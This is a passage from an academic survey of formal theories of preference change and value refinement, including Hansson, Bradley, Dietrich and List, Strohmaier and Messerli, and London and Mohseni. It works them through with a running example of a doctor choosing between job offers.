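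The second case has four options, A, B, C and D, ranked in that order, and the agent comes to prefer C to A. Twelve strict rankings are now possible. Counting reversed comparisons selects C–A–B–D and B–C–A–D, which each reverse two. Counting the options that receive a new desirability also selects B–C–D–A, because only A's changes, even though A now ranks below all three of the others. Summing distances selects the first two and C–B–A–D, where A and C swap places. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons gives the right answer on its own, while the other two measures, which he made for Bradley's model, must correct each other. But counting comparisons still leaves two rankings, with different options at the top.

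He recognises that a good reason can override the count. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who comes to prefer Chinese food to one of them may have reason to prefer it to the other too, and reversing the ranking could be right. Hansson's model can't easily express a rule such as "if this comparison changes, that one must change too".

Ana's concern for S works this way. Suppose the university post had a desirability of 6 on Monday, between the clinic's 3.8 and the hospital's 7.4. Raising S by 10 still takes the clinic to 12.8 and the hospital to 9.4. The university's new value depends on how likely S is there.

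| Probability of S at the university | New value of the university post | New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | Clinic, hospital, university | 2 |
| 0.5 | 11 | Clinic, university, hospital | 3 |
| 0.8 | 14 | University, clinic, hospital | 2 |

All three possible rankings appear, including the one that minimal change excludes. If the university post involves research on rural health, with an even chance of reaching people who lack care, Ana has a good reason to reverse every comparison she made on Monday. Grüne-Yanoff can reply that his principle no longer protects her old preferences, since she now has better reasons against them. That seems right, but it means that counting reversed comparisons is useful only to someone who knows that a preference has changed but not why. Once Ana knows what she has come to care about, she can calculate the rest of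 her preferences from that, and how many comparisons she reverses doesn't matter.

Grüne-Yanoff compared the models only on changes that begin with a single preference and involve no change of belief, a restriction he says largely disadvantages Bradley's Bayesian model. He also grants that Bradley's model contains relevant information about degrees of desire and belief that Hansson's lacks. He objects to how much it requires at the start. For example, his favourite lunch spot has 23 items on the menu, and when he notices that he has changed his mind about two of them, he can't apply Bradley's model until he has assigned desirabilities to all 23.

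### Preferences that are not yet settled

His third case concerns people who have not compared all their options. Suppose Ana prefers the hospital to the university post and the university post to the clinic, but has never compared the hospital with the clinic directly. She then comes to prefer the clinic to the university post, and later the university post to the hospital. Neither change requires her to revise any other preference.

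If Ana also had an explicit preference on Monday for the hospital over the clinic, the same two changes would leave her preferring the clinic to the university post, the university post to the hospital, and the hospital to the clinic. To break this cycle, she must give up one of her older preferences, but minimal change doesn't determine whether it should be the hospital over the clinic or the clinic over the university post. Hansson's logic can distinguish Ana with this explicit preference from Ana without it if it drops transitivity and forbids only cycles, whereas in Bradley's model both have the same desirability function.

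Grüne-Yanoff counts this in Hansson's favor, because it matters whether someone has a preference to lose. The advantage is smaller for a theory of reflection, because reflection can fill in missing preferences. If Ana prefers the clinic to the university post and the university post to the hospital, but has no view about the clinic and the hospital, the obvious next step is to conclude that she prefers the clinic to the hospital.

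In *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009), Bradley represents an agent who hasn't made up its mind with a set of pairs of credence and desirability functions, instead of a single pair. Each pair, which he calls an avatar, is a permissible way of making the agent's opinions precise. The agent prefers one option to another only if all its avatars do. It makes up its mind by discarding avatars, and it can withdraw an opinion by admitting new ones.

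Suppose that on Wednesday Ana knows S matters more to her than it did, but not how much more. One avatar raises S by 10 and prefers the clinic, 12.8 to 9.4. Another raises it by 3 and prefers the hospital, 8.0 to 6.5. Because they disagree, Ana has no preference between the posts. By Friday she is sure that S should rise by at least 6, and has discarded every avatar that raises it by less. At 6, the clinic scores 9.2 and the hospital 8.6, and the clinic's lead grows at higher figures. Ana therefore prefers the clinic, although she still doesn't know exactly how much more S matters.

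Avatars can resemble the hypotheses of an agent with value uncertainty, but they have no credences attached, and none of them has to be the true one. An agent with credences can average over its hypotheses. If Ana had given equal credence to the figures 10 and 3 on Wednesday, the clinic would have been worth 9.65 and the hospital 8.7, and she would have had a reason to choose the clinic at once. Avatars describe indecision better, but they help her less if she has to answer the employers on Wednesday.

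Each avatar still has a complete and transitive ranking, so the preferences that all the avatars share are transitive too. A set of avatars therefore can't represent Ana if she prefers the clinic to the university post and the university post to the hospital, but has no view on how the clinic compares with the hospital.

Researchers have studied how agents acquire preferences more than how they withdraw them. *Preference and Priorities* (2016) defines contraction for a logic in which preferences among options come from a priority graph, an ordering of the criteria that the agent applies. Suppose Ana is choosing between a post at a hospital, which is better for research, and one at a clinic, which is better for service. She ranks research above service, so she prefers the hospital. If she drops that ranking without replacing it, she no longer prefers the hospital, but she doesn't come to prefer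 the clinic either. The change in her criteria explains the change in her preference, much as a change in S did in Bradley's model.

Cadilhac and colleagues object that Hansson's logic leaves out beliefs, so it can't represent someone whose preferences change because their beliefs do. Like his, their model preserves consistency and minimises change, but it uses conditional preferences, each of which holds other things being equal. In one of their examples, a woman prefers smoking to not smoking, and a peaceful life to one in which her friends nag her. She believes she can't have both, and decides that peace matters more. She now prefers not to smoke if that will bring her peace, but still prefers to smoke if her friends will nag her anyway. Months later she has lost the taste for it and prefers not to smoke whatever her friends do.

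A list of preference statements can be short, because the agent treats each one as a default that more specific information can override. Ana could prefer the clinic to the hospital if she can reach people there who lack care, without assigning a value to every kind of career. The model can also accommodate options the agent had never thought of.

### The change that starts it all

Each of these models takes the first change as an input. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley separates changes of preference caused by beliefs from changes of taste, and concentrates on those caused by beliefs. Generalised conditioning can process a change of taste, but it takes the new desirability of S as given. Hansson's logic starts from a new preference sentence. Cadilhac and colleagues say they study how someone accommodates a new preference, "whatever its cause".

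As a result, the models can't be used to distinguish reflection from flattery. If the clinic's recruiter had talked Ana into valuing S 10 units more, the equations would have given the same 12.8 for the clinic and 9.4 for the hospital, and her attitudes would have been just as consistent. They also can't be used to explain why the same week of thought might leave another doctor's values unchanged, perhaps because she was more committed to them.

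The pattern of changes provides some evidence about the cause. If Ana has come to care about people who go without a doctor, she should also value other work that reaches them more than she did. A Saturday session at a free clinic in the city, with the same 0.9 probability of S, should also have risen by 9 units. If the recruiter had only made life in the country sound pleasant, Ana would feel no differently about the Saturday sessions. But a cleverer recruiter could have worked on her concern for these patients directly, and her preferences would then have changed in the same pattern as through honest reflection.

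## What makes a fundamental preference change?

Strohmaier and Messerli think philosophers as well as psychologists have reason to ask why Ana came to care more about patients who have no other doctor, because people judge a change of preference partly by its source. Someone who wants a different life partner because the weather has changed has no good reason for the new preference. If many of their preferences changed like this, we might doubt that they were a rational agent.

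### Options as bundles of properties

Dietrich and List assume that people want things for their properties, and that only some properties matter to a person at any one time. For example, someone who has suffered from gallstones may start to choose food by how healthy it is and stop caring how rich it tastes.

In their theory, an agent's preferences depend on a motivational state and a weighing relation. The motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently matter to the agent, which Dietrich and List call motivationally salient. The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties, and it stays the same when M changes. If M(x) is the set of properties in M that option x has, then

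x ≽_M y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y),

where x ≽_M y means that the agent in state M finds x at least as good as y.

Suppose the hospital post offers a good income and the clinic post offers service to people who need it. Ana's weighing relation is

{income, service} > {service} > {income} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty set, the place of any post with nothing that matters to her.

| What matters to Ana | Hospital | Clinic | Her preference |
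|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | {income} | ∅ | Hospital |
| Income and service | {income} | {service} | Clinic |
| Service only | ∅ | {service} | Clinic |
| Neither | ∅ | ∅ | Indifferent |

On Monday, only income matters to Ana, so she prefers the hospital. By Sunday, service matters to her too, and she prefers the clinic. Her preference can change this way without her learning anything new. Dietrich and List compare such a person to a wine drinker who has always known something about a wine's acidity and oak, but whose preferences never depended on them.

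The change also gives her more considerations to weigh, since income still matters to her on Sunday. If her weighing relation had ranked {income} above {service}, she would have preferred the clinic only if income had stopped mattering to her.

Some motivational states may be impossible for a given person. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that attention to money can crowd out the thought of helping others. If money has this effect on Ana, she can never think about income and service at the same time. She will prefer whichever post offers the one she is thinking about, and her ranking of {service} above {income} will not affect any of her preferences.

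### The axioms and the theorem

Dietrich and List prove that two axioms are enough to connect an agent's preference orders across different motivational states, which could otherwise be unrelated.

1. Only salient properties motivate. If M(x) = M(y), the agent in state M is indifferent between x and y.
2. Properties that neither option has make no difference. If M′ contains everything in M and some further properties, and neither x nor y has any of the further ones, then x ≽_M y if and only if x ≽_M′ y.

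For instance, the second axiom implies that if living by the sea began to matter to Ana, her preference between two inland posts would not change.

The theorem also requires that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state that contains only what they share. Given this condition, an agent's complete and transitive preference orders satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all.

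To see why, suppose Ana compares a post that counts as {income} with one that counts as {service}, and later, in a different motivational state, compares another such pair. Remove from each state every property that the other lacks. This leaves the same state in both cases, and it still includes income and service. None of the four posts has any of the removed properties, so by the second axiom her preference within each pair stays the same. In the shared state, the two income posts have the same salient properties, so by the first axiom she is indifferent between them, and likewise between the two service posts. She must therefore rank both pairs the same way.

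The proof fails without the condition on states. Suppose income matters to Ana only when prestige or security also does, and every well-paid job offers exactly one of the two. She could then satisfy both axioms and still rank income above nothing when she has prestige in mind but below nothing when she has security in mind.

If both of Ana's posts involve night shifts, the axioms still allow her preference between them to change when night shifts begin to matter to her, perhaps because she thinks exhaustion would spoil the satisfaction of service more than it would spoil a good salary. Dietrich and List also state a stronger axiom, under which a newly salient property can't change the preference between two options that both have it. If every subset of a possible state is also possible, this axiom makes the weighing relation separable, which means that adding the same properties to two sets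 never changes how they rank. They don't adopt the axiom in general, because how much one property matters may depend on which others matter.

A numerical version of the theory, in which Dietrich and List describe options by their positions on several dimensions, does have this separability. Under similar axioms, and if at least three dimensions can each produce a preference by themselves, the utility of an option x is

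u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j),

where the sum runs over the dimensions j in the salient set S, x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j is the value the agent gives to that position. Suppose Ana values the hospital at 5 for income and 1 for service, the clinic at 2 for income and 6 for service, and both at 3 for colleagues. If only income matters, the hospital leads by 5 to 2. Once service matters too, the clinic leads by 8 to 6. If colleagues then begin to matter, the totals are 11 and 9, and the clinic's lead is the same.

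The values v_j never change, so each dimension counts in full or not at all. Ana can't gradually come to care more about service unless the modeller divides it into several dimensions that become salient one at a time.

Dietrich and List argue that modest further assumptions make the theory testable, though it might seem flexible enough to explain any preference. For example, if at most three properties can matter to Ana at once, her options can fall into no more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference, so a strict ranking of nine posts would refute the assumption. To predict which post she will choose, a researcher also needs a hypothesis about which circumstances make which properties salient.

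### Does the weighing relation ever change?

Strohmaier and Messerli object that a fixed weighing relation rules out some changes that seem possible. Their example is a student who dislikes mathematics so much that any set of properties that includes it ranks below the empty set. Adapted to Ana, with service as the thing she dislikes, the weighing relation would be

{income} > ∅ > {income, service} > {service}.

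She then prefers the hospital if income, service, or both matter to her. If neither matters, she is indifferent. No shift in what is salient can make her prefer the clinic, so if she becomes devoted to service, her weighing relation must have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli can't think of a principle of rationality that would forbid such a change, and they think it would be bold to propose a psychological law against it. They conclude that the theory explains only some preference changes.

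Dietrich and List could answer that the clinic has another property, such as making its doctor feel needed, which Ana has always ranked highly but has only now noticed. This may sometimes be true. But if they could add a new property whenever a preference changed unexpectedly, no change could count against the theory.

Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that the preferences the theory explains are fundamental. Ana's preference for the clinic depends on both her weighing relation and her motivational state, and the weighing relation looks very much like a preference over sets of properties. Her preference between the posts would then be derived, with her motivational state playing the role that beliefs usually play.

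Dietrich and List had considered this reading themselves. One can take the weighing relation as a disposition to form preferences, as a set of judgements about what is better, or as a stable preference over options as the agent perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a latte and a flat white will be indifferent between them, and may form a preference after learning to tell them apart. On the last reading, Ana on Monday sees the clinic as a job with nothing to recommend it, and only her perception of it changes during the week. Dietrich and List thought the choice between the readings was partly "in the eye of the beholder", though according to Strohmaier and Messerli they later came to describe the weighing relation as a preference.

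That concession matters less than it may seem, because the change still starts from what matters to Ana rather than from her beliefs. The objection about fixed weights is more damaging. A person who comes to rank service above income after years of giving full attention to both has arguably changed more deeply than someone who does so because they have started thinking about service.

### Why one person changes and another does not

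Two people can go through the same experience and end up with different preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same margin. Early in their training they see a patient die. Both already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how it would feel, so neither learns anything relevant. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

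Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by proposing that people are more committed to some preferences than to others. In their theory, a commitment function, com, assigns a number to each of an agent's preferences, and a preference with a higher number takes a more intense experience to overturn. The theory represents an experience by the preferences it suggests and its intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle changes his mind because his commitment to preferring medicine is only 6, while Paris doesn't because hers is 8.

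In general, an agent may have to give up several preferences to accommodate a new one. Let P be the agent's present set of preferences. Of all the consistent rankings that include what the experience suggests, the theory selects the ranking Q with the smallest total

Σ com(R),

where the sum runs over the preferences R that are in P but not in Q. The agent moves to Q only if the intensity of the experience is greater than this total.

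Suppose Ana ranks the hospital first, the university post second and the clinic third. The strength of her commitment is 3 for preferring the hospital over the clinic, 4 for the hospital over the university post, and 1 for the university post over the clinic. She then has an experience that suggests preferring the clinic over the hospital.

| New ranking, best first | Commitments given up | Total |
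|---|---|---|
| Clinic, hospital, university | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| University, clinic, hospital | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Clinic, university, hospital | 3 + 4 + 1 | 8 |

If Ana changes at all, she moves the clinic to the top. Counting reversed comparisons left the first two rankings tied, and Hansson broke the tie with an index that comes with each revision. Here Ana's own commitments break the tie and also decide whether she changes. An experience of intensity 3.5 would be enough if it only had to overcome her commitment to preferring the hospital to the clinic. But she would also have to stop preferring the university to the clinic, which brings the total strength of the commitments to 4, so she keeps her old ranking.

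Commitment is different from strength of preference. The strength of Ana's preference for the hospital is the gap in utility between the two posts, and it determines how much she would give up to get the hospital post. Her commitment determines how much it would take to change her mind. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that a fickle lover may want one person above all others and want someone else two days later. Conversely, most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but only something like a conversion to a religion of poverty would make them prefer the smaller sum. Commitment is also different from wanting to have a preference, though they expect that wanting to have one would affect how committed someone is to it.

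The theory explains something only if commitments are more than a label for the fact that a preference survived. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open whether they are. A porcelain plate may survive a journey because someone packed it well or because it is tough. Likewise, commitments may be separate mental states that protect preferences, or they may simply be the preferences' own toughness. If they are just toughness, saying that Paris kept her preference because she was committed to it is not very informative. A psychologist would need some way to measure her commitment before the patient died.

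Intensity is slightly easier to measure. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, counting both extremes as intense, though they admit that this is a simplification. The intensity of an experience must also be comparable with the strength of a commitment, since the theory requires one to exceed the other. The theory also doesn't explain why the death of a patient suggests physics rather than, say, a specialism in which fewer patients die.

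Christian List proposed another way to define a preference's robustness, by how well it persists when different properties become salient. By this measure, Ana's preference for the clinic is more robust than her preference for the hospital, because it holds in two of her four motivational states rather than one. The measure needs no new mental states, but it can't distinguish Doyle from Paris if they share a weighing relation and the same possible motivational states.

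### How experiences add up

Under the commitment theory, an experience changes preferences only if it is intense enough. Ana could have twenty mild thoughts in favour of the clinic over a week, each of intensity 1, and still prefer the hospital, unless the modeller counts the week as a single experience. *Modelling change in individual characteristics* (Dietrich, 2008) provides a framework in which small influences can accumulate. The framework applies to any personal characteristic that varies by degree, such as a taste for wine, sympathy for someone else, or impatience.

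Dietrich measures the characteristic with a number called the state. The state alone doesn't determine how a person will respond to an experience. Two people may be equally peaceful before a war, but the war may make one of them much more aggressive because his peacefulness was less entrenched. Dietrich therefore gives each person a constitution, which includes the current state and whatever else affects how that state will change. A revision rule specifies the new constitution that results when a person with a given constitution has a given experience.

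In his linear model, a constitution is a state s with a strength x, and an experience is a pull towards some state s′ with a strength x′. The result is

new state = (x · s + x′ · s′) / (x + x′), new strength = x + x′.

Let Ana's state be the importance she gives to service, from 0 to 1, and suppose she prefers the clinic whenever it is above 0.4. On Monday it is 0.2, with strength 3. Imagining the talk with her old teacher pulls her towards 0.8 with strength 2, so her state becomes (0.6 + 1.6)/5 = 0.44 and she prefers the clinic. A colleague who starts at 0.2 with strength 8 reaches only 0.32 after the same exercise and still prefers the hospital. If Ana repeats the exercise, she reaches 0.54, a smaller step than before, because her constitution now has strength 5.

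Dietrich wants general reasons for choosing one such model over another, and proposes axioms that any model of this kind might satisfy. Attraction requires each experience to pull people towards one particular state, whatever state they are in. Indoctrination requires that if someone has the same experience repeatedly, then in the long run their starting state stops mattering, and so does any single experience that comes afterwards. Dietrich also assumes that any two successive experiences together count as an experience.

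Dietrich proves from these axioms that the order of two experiences makes no difference to the state towards which they jointly pull. In the linear model, suppose a friend's praise of city life pulls Ana towards 0.3 with strength 1. Combined with the imagined talk, it pulls her towards (1.6 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.63 whichever comes first, and she ends the week at about 0.42. Dietrich then derives that order makes no difference at all and, under further conditions, that change is linear. The result is surprising because none of the axioms refers to order. He points out that one can take the result as a justification for using simple models or as a warning that anyone who thinks order matters must reject one of the axioms.

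Reflection casts doubt on the assumption of attraction. Under attraction, a memory that pulls Ana towards less concern for service must do so from every higher level of concern, whether or not she has felt any shame. But her memory that everyone in her village felt ashamed of leaving mattered because it changed how she understood her own shame. If she had never felt ashamed, the memory might not have changed how much importance she gave to service.

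The Indoctrination axiom also fits reflection badly. In the linear model, going through the imagined talk ten times takes Ana to about 0.72, and further repetitions would bring her as close to 0.8 as one likes. Dietrich defends the axiom partly on the ground that the situation it describes is extreme. The axiom is plausible when a recruiter repeats the same flattery every evening. But if Ana goes through the same argument ten times and finds nothing new in it, the last nine times give her no further reason to change.

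### Reflection or only its result?

Dietrich's revision rule applies in the same way to all experiences, including drugs, puberty, earthquakes and the smile of a child. In one of his applications, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and each may cooperate early on to win the other's sympathy. The other player's sympathy grows by the same rule whether or not the kindness is sincere.

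Strohmaier and Messerli's theory seems to give reflection too little influence. On Thursday Ana worked out that two of her principles together favoured the clinic. She may have felt almost nothing as she did so, in which case the experience had hardly any intensity by their measure of pleasantness. A flattering dinner with the recruiter could have been far more intense. They raise the possibility that a good argument could affect how committed someone is to a preference, but leave the question of how to later work.

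Dietrich and List come closest to how Ana would describe her own change of mind. In their theory, the salient properties of an option are the agent's reasons for preferring it, so on Sunday Ana can explain that she prefers the clinic for the service it offers. But they leave it to psychology to explain how a property becomes salient, and mention attention, understanding, emotion and awareness as possibilities. Either a week of honest thought or a photograph in the clinic's brochure could take her from {income} to {income, service}.

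It isn't always clear that salience explains a preference, either. Dietrich and List allow two readings of their axioms. On the first, psychologists can identify salience independently, and the axioms are testable claims about how it affects preferences. On the second, a modeller uses the axioms to work out what is salient. If Ana prefers one of two posts that are alike in every respect thought to matter to her, the modeller concludes that something else matters to her too. Salience identified in this way can't explain her preference, because the modeller inferred it from that preference.

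Dietrich and List suggest criticising a preference change by comparing the properties that matter to the person in a given situation with those that ought to matter, and the person's weighing relation with those that are acceptable. The standards for both comparisons have to come from a separate account of prudence or morality. If both income and service are relevant to choosing a career, Ana has better reasons on Sunday than she had on Monday. If the recruiter had drawn her attention to the impressive job title instead, she might have preferred the clinic for a bad reason.

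Ana could make this comparison herself. She could notice that service now matters to her, ask whether it should, and stop giving it weight if she decided that it shouldn't. That would be recognisable as reflection. But in Dietrich and List's theory, the comparison is only an assessment of her current motivational state and doesn't affect the next one.

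## Is it worth refining one's values before acting?

Ana could answer both employers today by comparing what the two posts now seem worth to her, or she could first think harder about what each involves and what she wants from it. Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni argue in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that under fairly general conditions she should expect to gain by thinking first. They summarise this advice as "refine, then maximize". Their main theorem resembles Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, but Good's agent learns about the world, whereas theirs works out finer distinctions among its options and how much it values each one.

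### Splitting an option

Building on the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, London and Mohseni describe an agent's view of a decision by the propositions it has considered, a list of available acts, and the credences and desirabilities it gives them. An ideal agent would have considered every proposition and distinguished all the different acts it could carry out. A real agent's view leaves out some propositions and groups distinct acts together. For Ana, "take the hospital post" is a single act with desirability 8, and "take the clinic post" is another with desirability 7.

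In a refinement, the agent splits one act, A, into two. It takes two propositions it hadn't considered, B₁ and B₂, exactly one of which is true whenever A is, and replaces A on its list with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Ana knows that the hospital employs some doctors in its emergency department and others to train juniors, but she has never asked which role she would rather have. Once she does, she has three acts to compare instead of two. She can split an act into more than two by repeating the operation. If her list includes a catch-all act, "something I haven't thought of", she can also discover a wholly new option by splitting that.

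Before thinking about the roles, Ana doesn't know how she will value them. London and Mohseni represent her expectations by a probability distribution over the possible results. Each result gives the two finer acts desirabilities u₁ and u₂, and gives each act a probability. Let q be the probability she will then give to B₁ if she does A. They impose two conditions on her expectations.

The refinement reflection principle requires that

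Des(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂],

where E is the average over the possible results. Ana's present valuation of the hospital post must equal the valuation she expects to have, on average, after looking more closely. This applies van Fraassen's idea about credences to desirabilities.

Refinement uncertainty requires Ana to give some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. An earlier version of the paper used a stronger condition, which required a continuous distribution under which an exact tie had probability zero. The weaker condition suits Ana better because she may think there is a fair chance that she would like both roles equally.

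### Why refining a best option pays

By the theorem, if A is one of the agent's best acts and both conditions hold, the agent can expect its best act after refining A to be strictly better than its best act now. The proof compares a maximum with an average.

1. After refining the hospital post, Ana can choose the better of the two roles, so her best act is worth at least max(u₁, u₂).
2. The average q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂ can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. If the numbers differ and both roles have some probability, it is strictly smaller.
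3. By the reflection principle, this average has an expected value of Des(A), which is what her best act is worth now. By refinement uncertainty, there is some chance that the maximum is strictly larger than the average. The expected maximum is therefore greater than Des(A).

Suppose Ana is sure that one of the hospital roles would be worth 11 to her and the other 5, but can't yet tell which is which. If she took the post without thinking further, she would be equally likely to end up in either role, so the post is worth 8 on average. If she thinks first, she will choose the role worth 11, so thinking is worth 3 units to her.

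The theorem covers only refining a best act. If Ana instead split the clinic post, worth 7, into versions worth 6.5 and 7.5, she would gain nothing, because she would still choose the hospital at 8. If the versions were worth 4 and 10, she would gain 2. She might realise, for instance, that she could work at the clinic either as its only doctor or in partnership with the current one, and that she would love the partnership.

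In that case, she would prefer the hospital on Monday but a version of the clinic post by Sunday, without having learned any new fact. But if she didn't know which version of the clinic post she would get, it could still be worth 7 to her, less than the hospital. What she wants from her work has not changed either. London and Mohseni say they are modelling the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". If Ana stopped caring about income, describing that change would require a different model.

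### Who chooses the role?

The first step of the proof depends on Ana being able to choose between the roles. London and Mohseni build this into the operation by making each finer proposition an act that the agent can choose. Suppose instead that the hospital assigns roles by tossing a coin after doctors have signed their contracts. Ana could work out that she would much rather teach, but this would gain her nothing, because she would still have an even chance of each role and the post would still be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.

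The next table shows how the gain depends on her control. In every case she has thought about the roles, knows which is worth 11, and can still take the clinic post at 7.

| How the hospital fills the roles | Expected value after thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses | 11 | 3 |
| It grants her request with probability 0.8 | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.8 | 1.8 |
| It tosses a coin after she signs | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 8 | 0 |
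| It tosses a coin and tells her before she signs | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 7 = 9 | 1 |

In the last row, Ana can turn the hospital down if she draws the role worth 5. To do this, she needs to have thought about the roles and to know the result of the toss. If she knew only the result, she would value either role at 8 and sign.

Thinking can also help Ana if she has no say over the role. Suppose the hospital puts every new doctor in the emergency department, and she values the post at 8 because she thinks emergency work is equally likely to be worth 5 or 11 to her. If she concludes it is worth 5, she can take the clinic post instead, so thinking first is again worth 9 − 8 = 1. Here she gains by learning how much she values the whole option, as in the models of value uncertainty.

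London and Mohseni acknowledge in a footnote that an agent may be able to think in finer distinctions than it can act on. The coin toss therefore narrows the advice to refine first, though it isn't a counterexample to their theorem. The strict gain they prove comes from choosing among versions of an option, and for many important decisions, people can't choose the version. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for example, can think at length about what sort of child they would like, but can't choose which sort they will have.

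### When to stop

Refining one's values takes time, during which a job offer may expire. London and Mohseni therefore suppose that each refinement has a fixed cost c, and that the expected gains from successive refinements decrease, approaching zero. The best policy is then to keep refining as long as the next refinement's expected gain is at least c. If the first refinement's expected gain is less than c, the agent should act immediately.

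Suppose Ana expects to gain 3 units from distinguishing the hospital roles, 1.2 from distinguishing day work from night work within the better role, and 0.4 from thinking about which colleagues she would have. If she loses 1 unit for each evening she spends thinking, she should think for two evenings and then sign, for a net gain of (3 − 1) + (1.2 − 1) = 2.2. London and Mohseni compare this rule to results in the economics of search, in which a shopper keeps looking for a lower price until visiting another shop costs more than it is likely to save.

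The rule depends on the assumption that gains shrink. Suppose the first distinction would gain Ana only 0.5, but would lead her to notice another that would gain her 3. By the rule, she should not start, since 0.5 is less than the 1 she would lose by spending an evening on it. Yet over two evenings she would gain 3.5 and lose only 2. Early distinctions often matter most, as London and Mohseni suggest, but reflection on one's values may be an exception, because people sometimes have to reframe a question before they can make progress on it.

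Ana also needs to estimate in advance how much she would gain from thoughts she hasn't had. London and Mohseni reply that people already make rough estimates of this kind, since they expect to gain more from thinking about an unfamiliar problem than about one they have solved many times. Such estimates give Ana a reason to think longer about her first job than about her lunch, but they are much less precise than the figures 3, 1.2 and 0.4.

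### Conflicts between values

So far each option has had a single desirability. Ana may instead care about both income and service without knowing how much of one is worth how much of the other. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of such cases in *Hard Choices* (1990). He said they arise because people lack time to reconcile their values, or because there is no uniquely correct trade-off between them. London and Mohseni add a moral source of conflict. On some Kantian views, a trade-off is possible but wrong, because it would treat a person as exchangeable for something else.

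Levi's agent considers every way of weighting its values. If w is the weight of service, an option's overall value is

(1 − w) · income + w · service.

An option is admissible if it comes out best under at least one permissible weight. Suppose Ana rates her three options as follows.

| | Income | Service | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 4 | w is below 4/7 |
| Clinic | 4 | 7 | w is above 4/7 |
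| University | 5 | 5 | never |

If Ana has no view about w, the hospital and the clinic are both admissible. The university post is not, although it offers more service than the hospital and more income than the clinic. To choose between the hospital and the clinic, she can turn to a value she had kept in reserve, such as living near her family. Levi calls this arrangement of values, weights and tie-breakers a value structure. It requires less of an agent than a utility function does, and an agent can follow it without maximising any utility function.

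London and Mohseni describe inquiry in Levi's theory as a search for the right weights. In their own model, Ana can leave the weights unsettled and look for a better option. Suppose she realises that the hospital post could be on its street medicine team or in its private wing, at the same salary. The street medicine role rates 8 for service and the private wing role 0, which average to the hospital's 4. The street medicine role pays at least as much as anything else on her list and offers more service, so it is best whatever the weights are, except that it ties with the private wing role if only income counts. So she no longer has to decide how much income a unit of service is worth.

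Ana might be less lucky, with the two versions rating 6 and 2 for service. The clinic would still offer more service than either. The street medicine role would be best when w is below 0.8, and the clinic would be best when w is above 0.8. Ana would still face a conflict, but fewer weightings would favour the clinic.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving the conflict if the agent thinks one of the refined options could turn out at least as good as every other on both values and better on one. This adds little to the assumption, since the agent already considers such an outcome possible. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that outcome is for Ana. The example is more instructive, because it shows that someone can sometimes escape a hard choice between two values without ranking them.

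### Games and bargaining

Other people may respond to what an agent learns, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make people worse off for this reason. London and Mohseni argue that refining one's options can still benefit an agent, even in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses.

London and Mohseni start with a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium has each player choosing at random between two actions. One player then splits an action into two variants, whose payoffs differ slightly from the original ones by independent random amounts that average zero. Suppose each variant is equally likely to be 1 unit better or 1 unit worse for that player than the original action. At least one variant is better with probability 3/4, so the better variant's payoff is, on average, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5 higher than the original's. Because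 the changes to the two players' payoffs are independent, one player's gain need no longer be the other's loss. London and Mohseni state that both players can expect to gain in the equilibrium with the best overall result.

Much depends on that independence. London and Mohseni point out that in chess or poker, the rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players divide their moves. They also measure the gain at the most favourable equilibrium, which two opponents may not reach.

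Their result on bargaining is easier to apply. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. If they think only of shares of the orange, one can get more only if the other gets less. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, for pastries. Suppose the arborist values the seeds at 9 and the rind at 1, the baker values them the other way round, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems selects the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If they can only split the whole orange, each gets half, worth 5, for a product of 25. If they can divide the parts separately, the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker all the rind, each worth 9, for a product of 81. As with the hospital roles, this refinement wouldn't help them if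 they couldn't get the seeds out. London and Mohseni prove that both parties can expect to gain from such a refinement if they value the parts differently and can divide each part separately.

### Awareness growth

London and Mohseni's model belongs with earlier work on awareness growth, in which an agent comes to consider possibilities it had not considered before. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could consider it in the situation without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, Ana may know the word "teaching" and still be unaware, on Monday, of the option to teach at the hospital.

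Bradley distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth. In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility that its existing ones didn't include, as when Ana first thinks of working on a hospital ship. In a refinement, the agent divides an existing possibility into more specific ones. In both cases, Bradley's rule for credences, called reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the agent's old credences.

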